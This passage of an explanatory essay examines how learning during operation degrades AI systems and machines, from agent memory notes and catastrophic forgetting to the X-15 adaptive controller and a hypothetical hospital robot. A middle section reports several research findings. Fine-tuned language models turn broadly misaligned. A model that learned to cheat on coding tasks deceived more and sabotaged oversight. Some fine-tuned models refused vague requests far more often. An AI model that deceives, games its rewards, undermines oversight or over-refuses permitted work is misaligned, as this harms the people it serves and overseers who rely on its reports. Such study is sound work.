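These changes are easier to inspect and undo than changes to weights. A nurse with no training in machine learning could read the counter note and see what is wrong, or notice that a summary omits the manager's condition. Engineers could delete the bad note without touching anything else. Wang and colleagues showed that software can do part of this checking. A small model picked out the user's standing rules and stored them in a separate list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules. On two-option questions that tested whether a model would follow them, accuracy rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

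Reading the notes helps much less in predicting what the agent will do. Each note in the Harbin experiments was harmless by itself, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would have approved them all, yet the agent became less safe as the scaffold retrieved more of them. The notes also affect the agent in combination. If the planner has 200 notes and the scaffold retrieves three for each task, there are 1,313,400 possible sets, and the wording of each future request determines which set the scaffold retrieves.

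An agent may not act on what its notes contain. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that altered the experience given to agents built on 13 models, in nine environments, to see whether their decisions changed. The agents consistently relied on raw records of earlier runs, but they often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when those lessons were the only experience they had. Short lessons are the easiest for people to check, but they are therefore a less reliable guide than raw records to what the agent will do.

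So engineers still have to test the agent with its current notes. These tests are easier to set up for notes than for weights, because an engineer can run the same request with and without a note and compare the results. But each change to the notes, like each change to the weights, makes earlier test results less relevant.

### What companies sold in 2026

Late in 2025, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Most of what companies offered during 2026 was more modest and stored information outside a frozen model. Anthropic's programming interface can summarise long sessions and clear old results. In April, EverMind opened a public test of its system for distilling skills. In May, Memori Labs (2026) launched software that builds an agent's memory automatically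 from its actions, tool results and decisions, beginning with a version for OpenClaw. A planner with such software would collect notes that nobody had asked it to write.

Tools for removing memories were less developed than tools for storing and retrieving them. Bronsdon, writing in November, cites a survey of 435 papers on continuously running agents. The survey found more work on storing and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it.

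Engram (2026), a start-up that announced $98 million in funding in June, trains models in advance on an organisation's documents to form a compact memory that keeps improving with use. It is testing them with Microsoft inside Microsoft 365, and claims that they match or beat leading models while processing up to 100 times less text. If such a memory consists of learned numbers instead of sentences, nobody can read it to find and delete a bad note, so it lacks the main advantage that notes have over weights.

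## How new learning damages secondary functions

A single weight, unlike a note in an agent's memory, contributes to many abilities, so an update that improves one ability can damage an unrelated one. Engineers call it catastrophic forgetting when later learning overwrites the weights that an earlier ability relied on. In a delivery robot, secondary functions such as the warning tone are most at risk because the robot's daily work does little to practise or check them.

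### Two weights and two lessons

A network with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose the robot sets the volume of its warning tone by the formula

volume = w₁ × (person near) + w₂ × (night).

The inputs "person near" and "night" are each 1 or 0. A volume of 1 is loud and 0 is barely audible. The weights start at (1, 0), so the input (1, 0), a person near by day, correctly gives a volume of 1.

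Night staff then complain, and the robot learns that the volume should be 0 for the input (1, 1), which means a person is near at night. Its present weights give 1, so their sum has to fall by 1. Suppose the robot makes the smallest change that corrects the error, which is also the direction in which standard training moves the weights. Each weight falls by 0.5, giving (0.5, −0.5), and the night volume is now 0. But the daytime volume, which nobody had complained about, depends on w₁ alone, so it has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

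The network could store both lessons, since weights of (1, −1) give a volume of 1 by day and 0 by night. But those weights lie a distance of 1 from the starting weights, while (0.5, −0.5) is only about 0.71 away, and nothing in the night example favored the more distant pair. The robot lost its daytime tone because it learned from night examples alone, and a bigger network trained the same way could lose it too.

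*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) attributes forgetting in larger networks to the shared weights that also let them handle new cases and damaged input.

### From sums to language models

French describes the 1989 experiment that made the problem widely known. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 4, until it got all of them right, and then on the 17 sums that add 2. Within five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. By the tenth round it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was 0%. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

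Later experiments found that a network that seemed to have lost everything it had learned could often relearn it quickly, though not always. When researchers first trained a network on random samples from a subject with regular patterns, later lessons in that subject no longer wiped out the earlier ones. Developers of large language models do something similar when they train a model on a large, varied body of text before teaching it anything specific.

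Large models seem to forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after common kinds of further training. The study counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly afterwards, because getting one question right doesn't make up for forgetting the answer to another. It also corrected for lucky guesses, since a model that knows nothing and guesses among four options both times would go from right to wrong on about 19% of the questions.

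Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, much lower than earlier research had suggested, but it was consistently high in some models that had trained further on a narrow set of programming problems. Part of that loss was in the ability to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions with numbers as options, for example, such a model might reply with the number instead of the required letter.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and it can damage skills the model already had. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that after Qwen-2-7B, a mid-sized model, was fine-tuned, 9.1% of its answers on a mathematics test went from right to wrong. Its overall score fell from 46.2% to 39.7%, so only about 2.6% of its answers can have gone from wrong to right.

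### Why secondary functions go first

A robot will probably keep a learned ability as long as it keeps encountering examples of it and gets some feedback on whether it did well. A delivery robot gets both for its deliveries on every trip, but it may get neither for its warning tone.

Suppose a robot spends three months on night runs through basement corridors, where it hardly meets anyone and so rarely practises the tone it sounds near people. Each update after an empty trip weakens the tone by 1%, and a trip that practises the tone restores it completely. With practice on every tenth trip, the tone never falls below about 90% of its strength. With practice on every two-hundredth, it falls to about 13%. Real updates don't weaken an ability so evenly, and some would strengthen the tone by accident, but more damage can build up when the gaps between practice are longer.

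Sounding a tone on every trip does little to protect it from being lost if the robot gets no feedback on whether it was loud enough. The robot's reward might combine punctual deliveries with staff ratings. A loud tone can lower this reward, because people stop and turn round in the corridor, which delays deliveries, and night staff give lower ratings. The robot would then learn to make the tone quieter, which causes the same loss as forgetting.

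Neither kind of loss lowers the number of completed deliveries, so if the manufacturer uses that number to decide whether to keep an update, it will keep this one.

Experiments on language models support this reasoning, although none of them involved a robot. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven models, with up to 80 billion weights, on legal and medical material, then compared each with its original version on 28 adapted tests. After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored slightly better on standard tests of knowledge (up 0.4%) and of following instructions (up 0.7%), but its score for working in several languages fell by 16.4%. A law firm that ran only the standard tests would have missed this decline. Similarly, after further training, a robot that speaks its warnings in several languages could pass every check in English and still fail to warn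 a visitor who understands only Turkish.

Default behaviour also changed a lot. Gemma models trained to imitate example answers refused vaguely worded requests much more often, and their compliance with these fell by 54.9%. Training on preferences between pairs of answers did far less damage. In a controlled comparison, it reduced performance across all tests by an average of under 3%, compared with 12.7% for imitation.

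The models' use of tools and their handling of long texts mostly held up, although the legal training did not target either. Harmon and colleagues found that bigger models usually forget less, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent advantage to size. Secondary functions tend to degrade first, but not always, so a designer who wants to know which functions an update has damaged has to test them all.

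### Better on average, worse where it used to work

An update can also raise a system's overall score while causing errors on cases that the old version handled correctly. Engineers call each of these errors a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested.

Suppose the old robot picks the right door for 900 of 1,000 test deliveries, and the updated robot for 930. The update may have corrected 70 deliveries and caused 40 others to go wrong. In that case, the negative flip rate is 4%, even though accuracy has risen by three percentage points. Staff who used to receive those 40 deliveries will now see them go to the wrong door.

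Such flips can occur even when the training material stays the same. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* describes earlier work in which two models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training had many flips between them. *MUSCLE* (2024) found flips in a range of language-model updates, with rates above 60% in some cases. These high rates come partly from tasks such as summarising, where the score is continuous and even a slight decline counts as a flip. Flips were also more common when the overall gain was small. This matters for a robot that updates after every trip, because each update brings only a small gain.

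People who work with a machine also adapt to its mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge useless. Suppose that before an update, a hospital's delivery robot goes to the wrong door in 50 of 1,000 deliveries, all of them in a newly built wing. The porters there know this, so they check every delivery and correct the errors. After the update, the robot makes only 20 errors per 1,000 deliveries, but they are scattered over wards where nobody checks, so the number of uncaught errors rises from none to 20.

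Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if what people have learned about the previous version still holds. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary machine learning did not produce compatible updates. They proposed a training objective that penalises new errors and lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes the danger as a loss of both performance and trust. The porters needed months to learn where the old robot went wrong. If the robot changes every day, no version lasts long enough for them to learn its errors.

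### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

The most surprising side effects appear in language models that researchers deliberately fine-tune on bad examples. These experiments measure how far the effects of narrow training can spread. They do not involve learning during operation, so they do not show how often this happens in daily use.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 fixed beforehand. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as teaching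 material for a security course. In the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect well beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers instead of giving it examples to copy. This is closer to how a robot learns from ratings, although the researchers rewarded bad answers on purpose. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026)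 reports that four models trained on three kinds of bad advice gave bad answers at rates between 16.67% and 35%, and very few after training on good advice.

One explanation is that the model learns what sort of character it is supposed to be. The OpenAI group separated GPT-4o's internal activity into components and found one, labelled "toxic persona", that grew stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. If this explanation is right, the bad examples are evidence about who is giving the advice, and someone who knowingly gives dangerous car advice probably behaves badly in other ways too. A competing explanation, similar to the case of the two weights, is that some of the weight changes that serve the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour, and the wider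 misconduct is a side effect.

Nadaf tested these accounts on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. He located an internal pattern for recklessness before any bad training and blocked it throughout the fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. This is good evidence that the pattern already existed and that the training used it. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In a separate test, Nadaf's models trained on the "educational" code gave at least as many bad answers as those trained on the plain insecure code, the opposite of what Betley and colleagues had found.

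Other results also fit poorly with the idea that the model takes on a single bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers but still described themselves as aligned AI systems. The damage also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would be affected, so engineers may one day foresee some of this harm.

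Researchers disagree about how lasting the change is. The OpenAI group reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery, but attributes it largely to the length of the answers in the training data. When the lengths were evened out, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

There is little evidence that ordinary learning would cause such a change. When the OpenAI group fine-tuned models on text that people had written naturally, the models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, but it did not become broadly malicious. A hospital robot that earns good ratings for taking shortcuts is most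 like this last case, and its maker would be unwise to check only the function in which it takes them.

### What the remedies leave unprotected

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. In the two-weight robot, the night lesson leaves the weights at (0.5, −0.5). One daytime example then corrects w₁, giving (1, −0.5), and the next night lesson gives (0.75, −0.75). Another daytime example and night lesson give (0.875, −0.875). The daytime volume after each night lesson therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, and the weights approach (1, −1), which satisfies both lessons.

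Language models can generate the old examples themselves. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on four digit tasks, one after another, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time. When they used a frozen copy of the model to generate practice examples of the earlier tasks, the forgetting vanished. The same method nearly eliminated forgetting when they trained a model with a billion weights to write code for designing computer chips. Replay failed only when the model was near its capacity. A model with 6 million weights that had already trained on 100 billion word fragments could not learn more Spanish without losing some of its English.

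Replay protects only the functions that appear in its stored examples. If the tone matters in one trip out of a thousand, it will appear in about one in a thousand examples in a representative sample of past trips. Training on a copy made after the tone has faded will reproduce the faded tone. Designers can store extra examples of rare functions, but only of functions they have thought of. Too much replay also makes a model less able to learn new tasks.

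A different remedy penalises changes to important weights. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation. In outline, training minimises

error on the new lesson + λ × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ measures how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The daytime tone depends only on w₁, so F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The night lesson then moves only w₂, and the weights go straight to (1, −1).

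On small problems, the method works about as well as this suggests. In a replication under the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found much less forgetting on two image benchmarks, but slightly slower learning of new tasks. According to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), how broadly the method applies was still unsettled.

The penalty's weak point is the choice of old tasks, because protecting some functions can shift the damage onto functions the designers left out. Suppose they calculate F from a task that depends only on w₂, and leave out the daytime tone. The penalty holds w₂ at 0, so the night lesson changes only w₁, which falls to 0. The daytime tone is now barely audible, whereas without the penalty it would have kept half its volume.

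Some engineers instead blend the weights of the old and new versions. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found that this reduced negative flips in classification tasks while keeping the new version's gain in accuracy. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Blending works less well for larger changes. In tests by Harmon and colleagues, mixing in even a little of the older version made two of three language models worse. Thede and colleagues found that blending kept old abilities only by giving up some of the new ones.

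Separate modules protect old abilities best, because training one module cannot overwrite the weights in another. French describes early networks that assigned unfamiliar input to unused units, and others that reduced the overlap between old and new knowledge. Networks with less overlap forgot less but were often worse at handling new examples. LoRA, a common modern compromise, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The added weights still influence every answer, so the model can still lose old abilities. Thede and colleagues found the usual trade-off between learning new material and keeping old abilities, and Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

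A designer could have a fixed circuit, separate from the learning system, sound the warning tone whenever someone is within three metres. Updates could not then change the tone, but they could still shorten the warning by changing how the robot drives. A robot that passes people at half a metre per second gives them six seconds' notice. If it learns to pass them at one metre per second to save time, they get only three.

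## How a learning system loses its main function

A delivery robot can still deliver if its warning tone fades, but not if it cannot hold its course. Learning can cause that failure by changing the part of the robot that steers. The robot can also lose its main function over months or years if its network gradually loses the ability to learn and the robot fails to keep up with changes in the hospital. Engineers encountered the steering problem decades ago in self-tuning controllers, one of which was moving an aircraft's control surfaces when the aircraft broke up in 1967.

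### Controllers that tune themselves

A controller measures how far a machine is from where it should be and applies a correction. Its gain is how strongly it corrects an error. Suppose the robot measures its distance from the middle of the corridor ten times a second. With a gain of 0.5, it corrects an error of 10 cm by 5 cm, then the remaining 5 cm by 2.5 cm, and so on. Each step turns an error e into

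(1 − k) × e,

where k is the gain. Any gain between 0 and 2 brings the robot back to the middle. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, and the robot swings ever wider.

The best gain depends on circumstances. For example, a robot may respond less to a steering command when it carries a heavy load. An adaptive controller therefore adjusts its gain while it works, which is learning in operation even if the gain is the only number it learns. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), which covers seven decades of adaptive control, describes the field's goal as controlling uncertain systems in real time through adaptation and learning.

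A famous example is the MH-96, an adaptive controller that Honeywell built for the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA operated from 1959 to 1968. One of the three X-15s had the MH-96, and the other two had fixed-gain controllers. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains why a single gain suited the plane badly. At its highest altitude, 108 km, the control surfaces had almost no air to push against, but on the way down a small movement of them had a large effect.

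A control loop starts to oscillate when its gain gets too high. The MH-96 used this effect to set its gain, monitoring its own commands for small oscillations at the frequency where instability would begin. It raised the gain while these stayed below a set size and lowered it when they grew larger. The aircraft was deliberately kept close to instability because a higher gain made it follow the pilot's commands more closely.

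### Controllers proved stable on paper

The limit of 2 for the robot's gain assumes that each correction responds to the present error. Suppose instead that the camera needs a tenth of a second to process its image, so that each correction responds to the error one step earlier:

next error = present error − k × previous error.

With the delay, the robot settles only if the gain k is below 1. If k is 1.2 and the robot has been 10 cm too far right for two steps, then over the next five steps it is 2 cm, 14 cm and 11.6 cm too far left, then 5.2 cm and 19.1 cm too far right. A designer who left the delay out of the model could prove that a gain of 1.2 is safe, and the proof would be correct for a robot without a delay. Engineers use the term "unmodelled dynamics" for the delays and vibrations that a model leaves out.

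Engineers who use a fixed gain allow for such omissions by setting it well below the limit. A gain of 0.5 could double before the delayed robot became unstable, so its "gain margin" is 2. Dydek (2007) points out in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* that gain margins and similar tools do not apply to adaptive controllers. An adaptive gain can grow past the limit, however large its initial margin.

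Around 1980, theorists proved that several kinds of adaptive controller would always settle, provided that the designer's model had the right form. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein tested what happens when it does not, most fully in a 1985 paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their best-known example is a machine that the designer describes by the fraction 2/(s + 1), a standard notation for a single slow response. For this model, no feedback gain is too high. The real machine also has a fast response that the designer ignored, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). Feedback with gain k gives the two together the equation

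s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.

The motion of such a system grows when the gain k is above about 17, because the last part, 229 + 458k, then exceeds 31 × 259, or 8,029.

In simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, the gains rose past the limit when the command to the machine contained an oscillation at about 2.6 cycles per second, the frequency at which the loop becomes unstable. A small disturbance in the measurements could also push the gains up until control failed. They concluded that the published controllers were likely to become unstable on real machines, which always have fast responses and disturbances that the model omits.

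### Drift and bursting

The delivery robot can show how a disturbance does this. Many adaptive controllers raise the gain in proportion to the square of the error:

new k = k + γ × e².

The rule makes sense if a persistent error means that the gain is still too low. Without sensor noise, the error would shrink to nothing and the gain would stop rising, but real sensors always have some noise. Suppose that noise keeps the average squared error at 1 cm² and that γ is one millionth. The gain then takes 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving, to rise from 0.5 to the limit of 1. The real time would be shorter, because errors grow as the gain approaches the limit. Engineers call this noise-driven rise parameter drift. The robot drives well until shortly before the gain reaches the limit, and no part is faulty.

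Other controllers estimate how strongly the machine responds to a command and calculate the gain from that. Suppose a robot sets its gain to 0.5 divided by the estimated response, whose true value is 1. While it drives down a long, straight corridor it hardly steers, so its measurements contain almost no information about how it responds to steering, and noise makes the estimate drift. If the estimate falls to 0.4, the gain rises to 1.25 and the robot begins to swerve. The large movements let the controller estimate the response accurately again, so the gain returns to 0.5. The robot then drives straight, and the estimate starts to drift again.

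This is called bursting, and it is hard to diagnose because the oscillation removes its own cause. A technician called to inspect a swerving robot may find it driving normally. Engineers can prevent both problems by stopping the updates while errors are no larger than the sensor noise, or by capping the gain. A cap of 0.8 would protect this robot, but engineers would need to know about the camera's delay to choose that value.

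### The loss of the X-15

According to NASA's 1971 report, the MH-96 adaptive controller performed well over 65 flights. Pilots noticed only one of the two persistent failures that affected its performance. They rated the aircraft about the same as the two with fixed-gain controllers in most phases of flight, but preferred it during re-entry, when conditions changed most. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the aircraft acceptable to fly even after engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly it unaided.

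According to the report, however, the gain was away from its ideal value most of the time, usually without the pilot noticing. Turbulence and electrical noise lowered it. Large signals could raise it by saturating the electronics and masking the small oscillations that should have lowered it. On two flights, this raised the gain past the limit, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

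On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline. About a minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment began to disturb the electrical system, and it continued for nearly three minutes. Adams had an instrument set to a display mode that pilots seldom used. The aircraft drifted off its heading while ground controllers told him it looked good, and it went into a spin. Adams came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 then drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds later the aircraft began to break up.

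*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The accident is therefore an obvious test of whether learning in operation causes such losses, but engineers disagree about the role adaptation played.

In their 2008 paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 and its MH-96 controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controlled pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun. The controller's gain oscillated, and it could not recover the aircraft. Dydek and colleagues then designed a new adaptive controller that built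 on a conventional one, accounted for how far the surfaces could move and limited its own parameters. With this controller and the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft flew the mission almost as well as if nothing had failed.

This is good evidence that an adaptive controller can cope with a severe fault that the MH-96 cannot. It is weaker evidence about the crash, because the 80% figure is an assumption. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh, who had the record of the last flight, describe a different effect, in which electrical noise repeatedly drove the gain too low and slowed its return. The simulated aircraft also never came out of its spin, whereas Adams's did, so its final oscillation took place in different conditions. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the journal version, describes more cautiously how events "might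 have led" to the instability.

In a 2017 article in the *Journal of Aircraft*, Orr and Dennehy reexamined the final oscillation and found that the adaptation was not a causal factor. They blamed the controller's structural filters, whose designers had not allowed for the limited speed of the hydraulic actuators that moved the surfaces. The filters kept the controller from shaking the tail at its natural frequency, but they also delayed the controller's signals. A delay lowers the gain at which a loop becomes unstable, as in the robot with the slow camera. NASA's 1971 report had already mentioned that the filter caused oscillations, which engineers reduced by using a weaker filter and lowering the range of gains.

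The actuators added a further delay during large movements because they could turn a surface by at most 26° per second. A surface that swings A degrees to each side f times a second has to reach a speed of 2π × f × A, so at one swing a second it lags behind the command if the swing is more than about 4° each way. A control loop that looks stable for small movements can therefore oscillate after a large one, such as recovery from a spin, even if its gain is fixed at the same value.

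Barshi and colleagues are less willing to rule out the adaptive part as a cause. The contributing factors they list include the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain and an adaptive gain design that let a controller failure interfere with the pilot's control. They conclude that the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. But disengaging it would also have removed the filters and the rest of the loop, so this does not settle whether the adaptation was at fault. The 2017 explanation fits the physics better, though an adaptive rule that seeks the highest stable gain leaves little margin for a delay that its designers overlooked.

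Flight 3-65 is a poor example of a machine that became unpredictable because it learned, since engineers could have foreseen the oscillation. Investigators explained it with describing functions, an early twentieth-century method that approximates parts such as a speed-limited actuator by a gain and a delay that depend on the size of the movement (NASA, 2015). The accident also required untested equipment, a confusing display and poor communication from the ground.

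The three aircraft made 199 flights with one fatal accident, which is weak evidence about whether the adaptive controller made flying more or less dangerous. The aircraft with that controller made 65 of the flights, so even if every flight had been equally risky, there was about a one in three chance that the accident would happen to it.

NASA still included an adaptive controller in the baseline design of its Space Launch System rocket, after testing the software on more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories flown by an F/A-18 jet. The controller adjusts the strength of a fixed design, and its engineers kept it simple enough that they could relate it to the usual stability margins. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) describes a controller designed for the actuator problem, which allows for how far and how fast the control surfaces can move.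 In simulations of an unstable hypersonic vehicle, it followed its commands, while non-adaptive and standard adaptive controllers performed unacceptably.

### Networks that stop learning

Long training can damage a steering network even though it has no single gain that can climb past a limit. The network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, even without catastrophic forgetting. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) treats plasticity as the question of whether a model that has trained for a long time can still improve on new material within a fixed amount of training.

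*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known evidence. The researchers trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, such as two animals, then repeated this with thousands of new pairs. They tested it only on the pair it had just learned, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score. With one training setting, the network classified 89% of images correctly on an early pair but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model. The later pairs were no harder on average, because the researchers drew all the pairs at random.

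The same group trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk by reinforcement learning, changing the friction between its feet and the floor every two million time steps. A standard learning method did well at first but then handled the changes worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the robot's walking improved for about three million time steps and then deteriorated, and after 20 million the robot was failing on every attempt.

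In this second test, the robot lost its main function even though no part broke, no one attacked it and its surroundings stayed the same. Every update followed the learning rule. The data still changed through the feedback loop, because changes in how the robot walked also changed how it fell. If the researchers had frozen the network after three million steps, the robot would still have been able to walk.

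A delivery robot whose network has lost plasticity but kept its old skills could fail less visibly. It would deliver normally as long as the building stayed the same, but if the pharmacy moved, it might practise the new route for weeks without mastering it. To staff, a robot that had been reliable for years would suddenly seem useless, and an engineer who compared its software with the design would find no difference. The manufacturer could detect the problem earlier by occasionally giving a copy of the network an unfamiliar route and measuring how quickly it learns.

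### Why plasticity fades

Part of the explanation lies in units that switch off. A common kind of unit takes an input x and produces

max(0, w × x + b),

so its output is never negative. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, w is 1 and b is −0.2. If one large update moves b to −1.5, the sum is negative for every input and the output is always 0. Training changes a weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the result. For this unit a small change alters nothing, so training leaves it as it is, unless earlier layers begin to send it larger inputs. Each such "dormant" unit leaves the network with less to learn with.

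Large weights can also slow learning. Many networks rescale their signals so that a unit's output depends on the direction of its weights, not their overall size. If the weights grow tenfold, a basic training step turns their direction only a hundredth as far as before, so the network barely changes as it trains. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links loss of plasticity both to this shrinking of the effective step and to changes in the curvature of the error that training reduces.

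*FIRE* (2026) lists possible warning signs that a network is losing its ability to learn, including dormant units, growing weights and a collapse in the variety of features it computes. Researchers have not agreed on one cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations based on dormant units, on curvature and on "spectral collapse", a related loss of variety in the directions in which training can change the network. These may all occur at once, so a manufacturer that watched only for dormant units could miss the problem.

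The remedies address the suspected causes. Dohare and colleagues modified the usual training method to continually reset a small fraction of little-used units to random values, and networks trained this way kept their ability to learn. Other methods move all the weights part of the way back towards an earlier state, or penalise weights that move too far from their starting values. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* proposes raising the learning rate again after it has fallen, which restores many of the conditions that help a network learn early in training.

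These remedies can make a network forget. Resetting too much of it erases what it knows, and a high learning rate lets each new experience overwrite more of the old. *FIRE* aims to keep the network close to its earlier state while restoring its ability to learn. A hospital robot that keeps this ability can still change its behaviour a great deal, so its old test results go out of date faster than those of a robot that has almost stopped learning.

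How soon an ordinary robot would run into this problem is uncertain, because the evidence comes mainly from benchmarks and simulations. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) challenges the assumption in earlier research that tasks change abruptly, and finds the problem much smaller when the surroundings change gradually. A hospital robot may face both kinds of change, since floors wear gradually but a new wing may open in a single day. The paper also finds that artificial intermediate steps between an old task and a new one reduce the loss of plasticity, so the manufacturer could have the robot practise in a simulator on corridors that blend the old building with the new wing.

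### Frozen machines in a changing hospital

Freezing the robot prevents drift, bursting and loss of plasticity in operation, but it also prevents the robot from keeping up. Suppose that it starts with every route right, and that each month a random 1% of routes change so much that its old behaviour fails on them. After n months, a frozen robot still handles

0.99ⁿ

of its routes. That is 89% after one year and 55% after five. Nothing in the robot has changed, but it has lost nearly half of its main function.

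A robot that promptly relearns each changed route would keep handling close to 100% of its routes. If it could no longer learn at all after three years but kept its skills, it would then decline at the same rate as the frozen robot and still handle about 79% of its routes after five years. Loss of plasticity alone therefore does not make learning worse than freezing. Learning becomes worse when further updates damage abilities the robot already had, as they did in the simulated walker.

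Fixed controllers can fail for the same reason as frozen networks. Suppose the robot with the slow camera has a fixed gain of 0.9, just below its limit of 1. A maintenance crew fits new tyres with better grip, so each steering command moves the robot 1.3 times as far. The effective gain is now 1.17, and the robot swerves more and more widely until it hits a wall. An adaptive controller that measured the stronger response could have lowered its gain in time.

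The frozen robot's decline is easier to predict, because engineers can test one copy on the hospital's current routes each month and apply the result to every robot in the building. A new release can also restore a frozen robot's lost function, but the manufacturer has to choose whether to start training from the old weights or from random ones. Starting from the old weights takes less computation, but networks trained this way can handle new cases less well. A manufacturer that builds each year's version on the last may therefore introduce loss of plasticity into robots that never learn on the ward.

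## How learning in operation leads to injury

Only some lost functions lead to injury. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, uses "failure" for any loss of intended function and "accident" for a failure that harms people unintentionally. A learning delivery robot's failure can become an accident if it removes a safeguard, such as the warning tone, or stops deliveries that patients depend on. The robot can also injure someone by trying out an action, or by taking one that it learned because the action scored well.

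### The warning tone fades

Suppose updates have made the robot's warning tone almost inaudible. The robot still passes its self-test, because the loudspeaker works. Nurses who have worked beside the robot for a year step back from a cupboard without looking, since they are used to hearing it come.

The robot can still make an emergency stop, so losing the tone rarely injures anyone straight away. Suppose the robot passes 200 people a day. With the tone, one person in 10,000 steps into its path, and without it, one in 1,000 does. The emergency stop prevents 99 in 100 of the resulting collisions. A robot with a working tone hits someone about once in 5,000 days, and a robot without one about once in 500. In a hospital with five robots, the average time between collisions falls from about 1,000 days to about 100. Staff would see no difference for weeks at a time, even though the risk is ten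 times higher.

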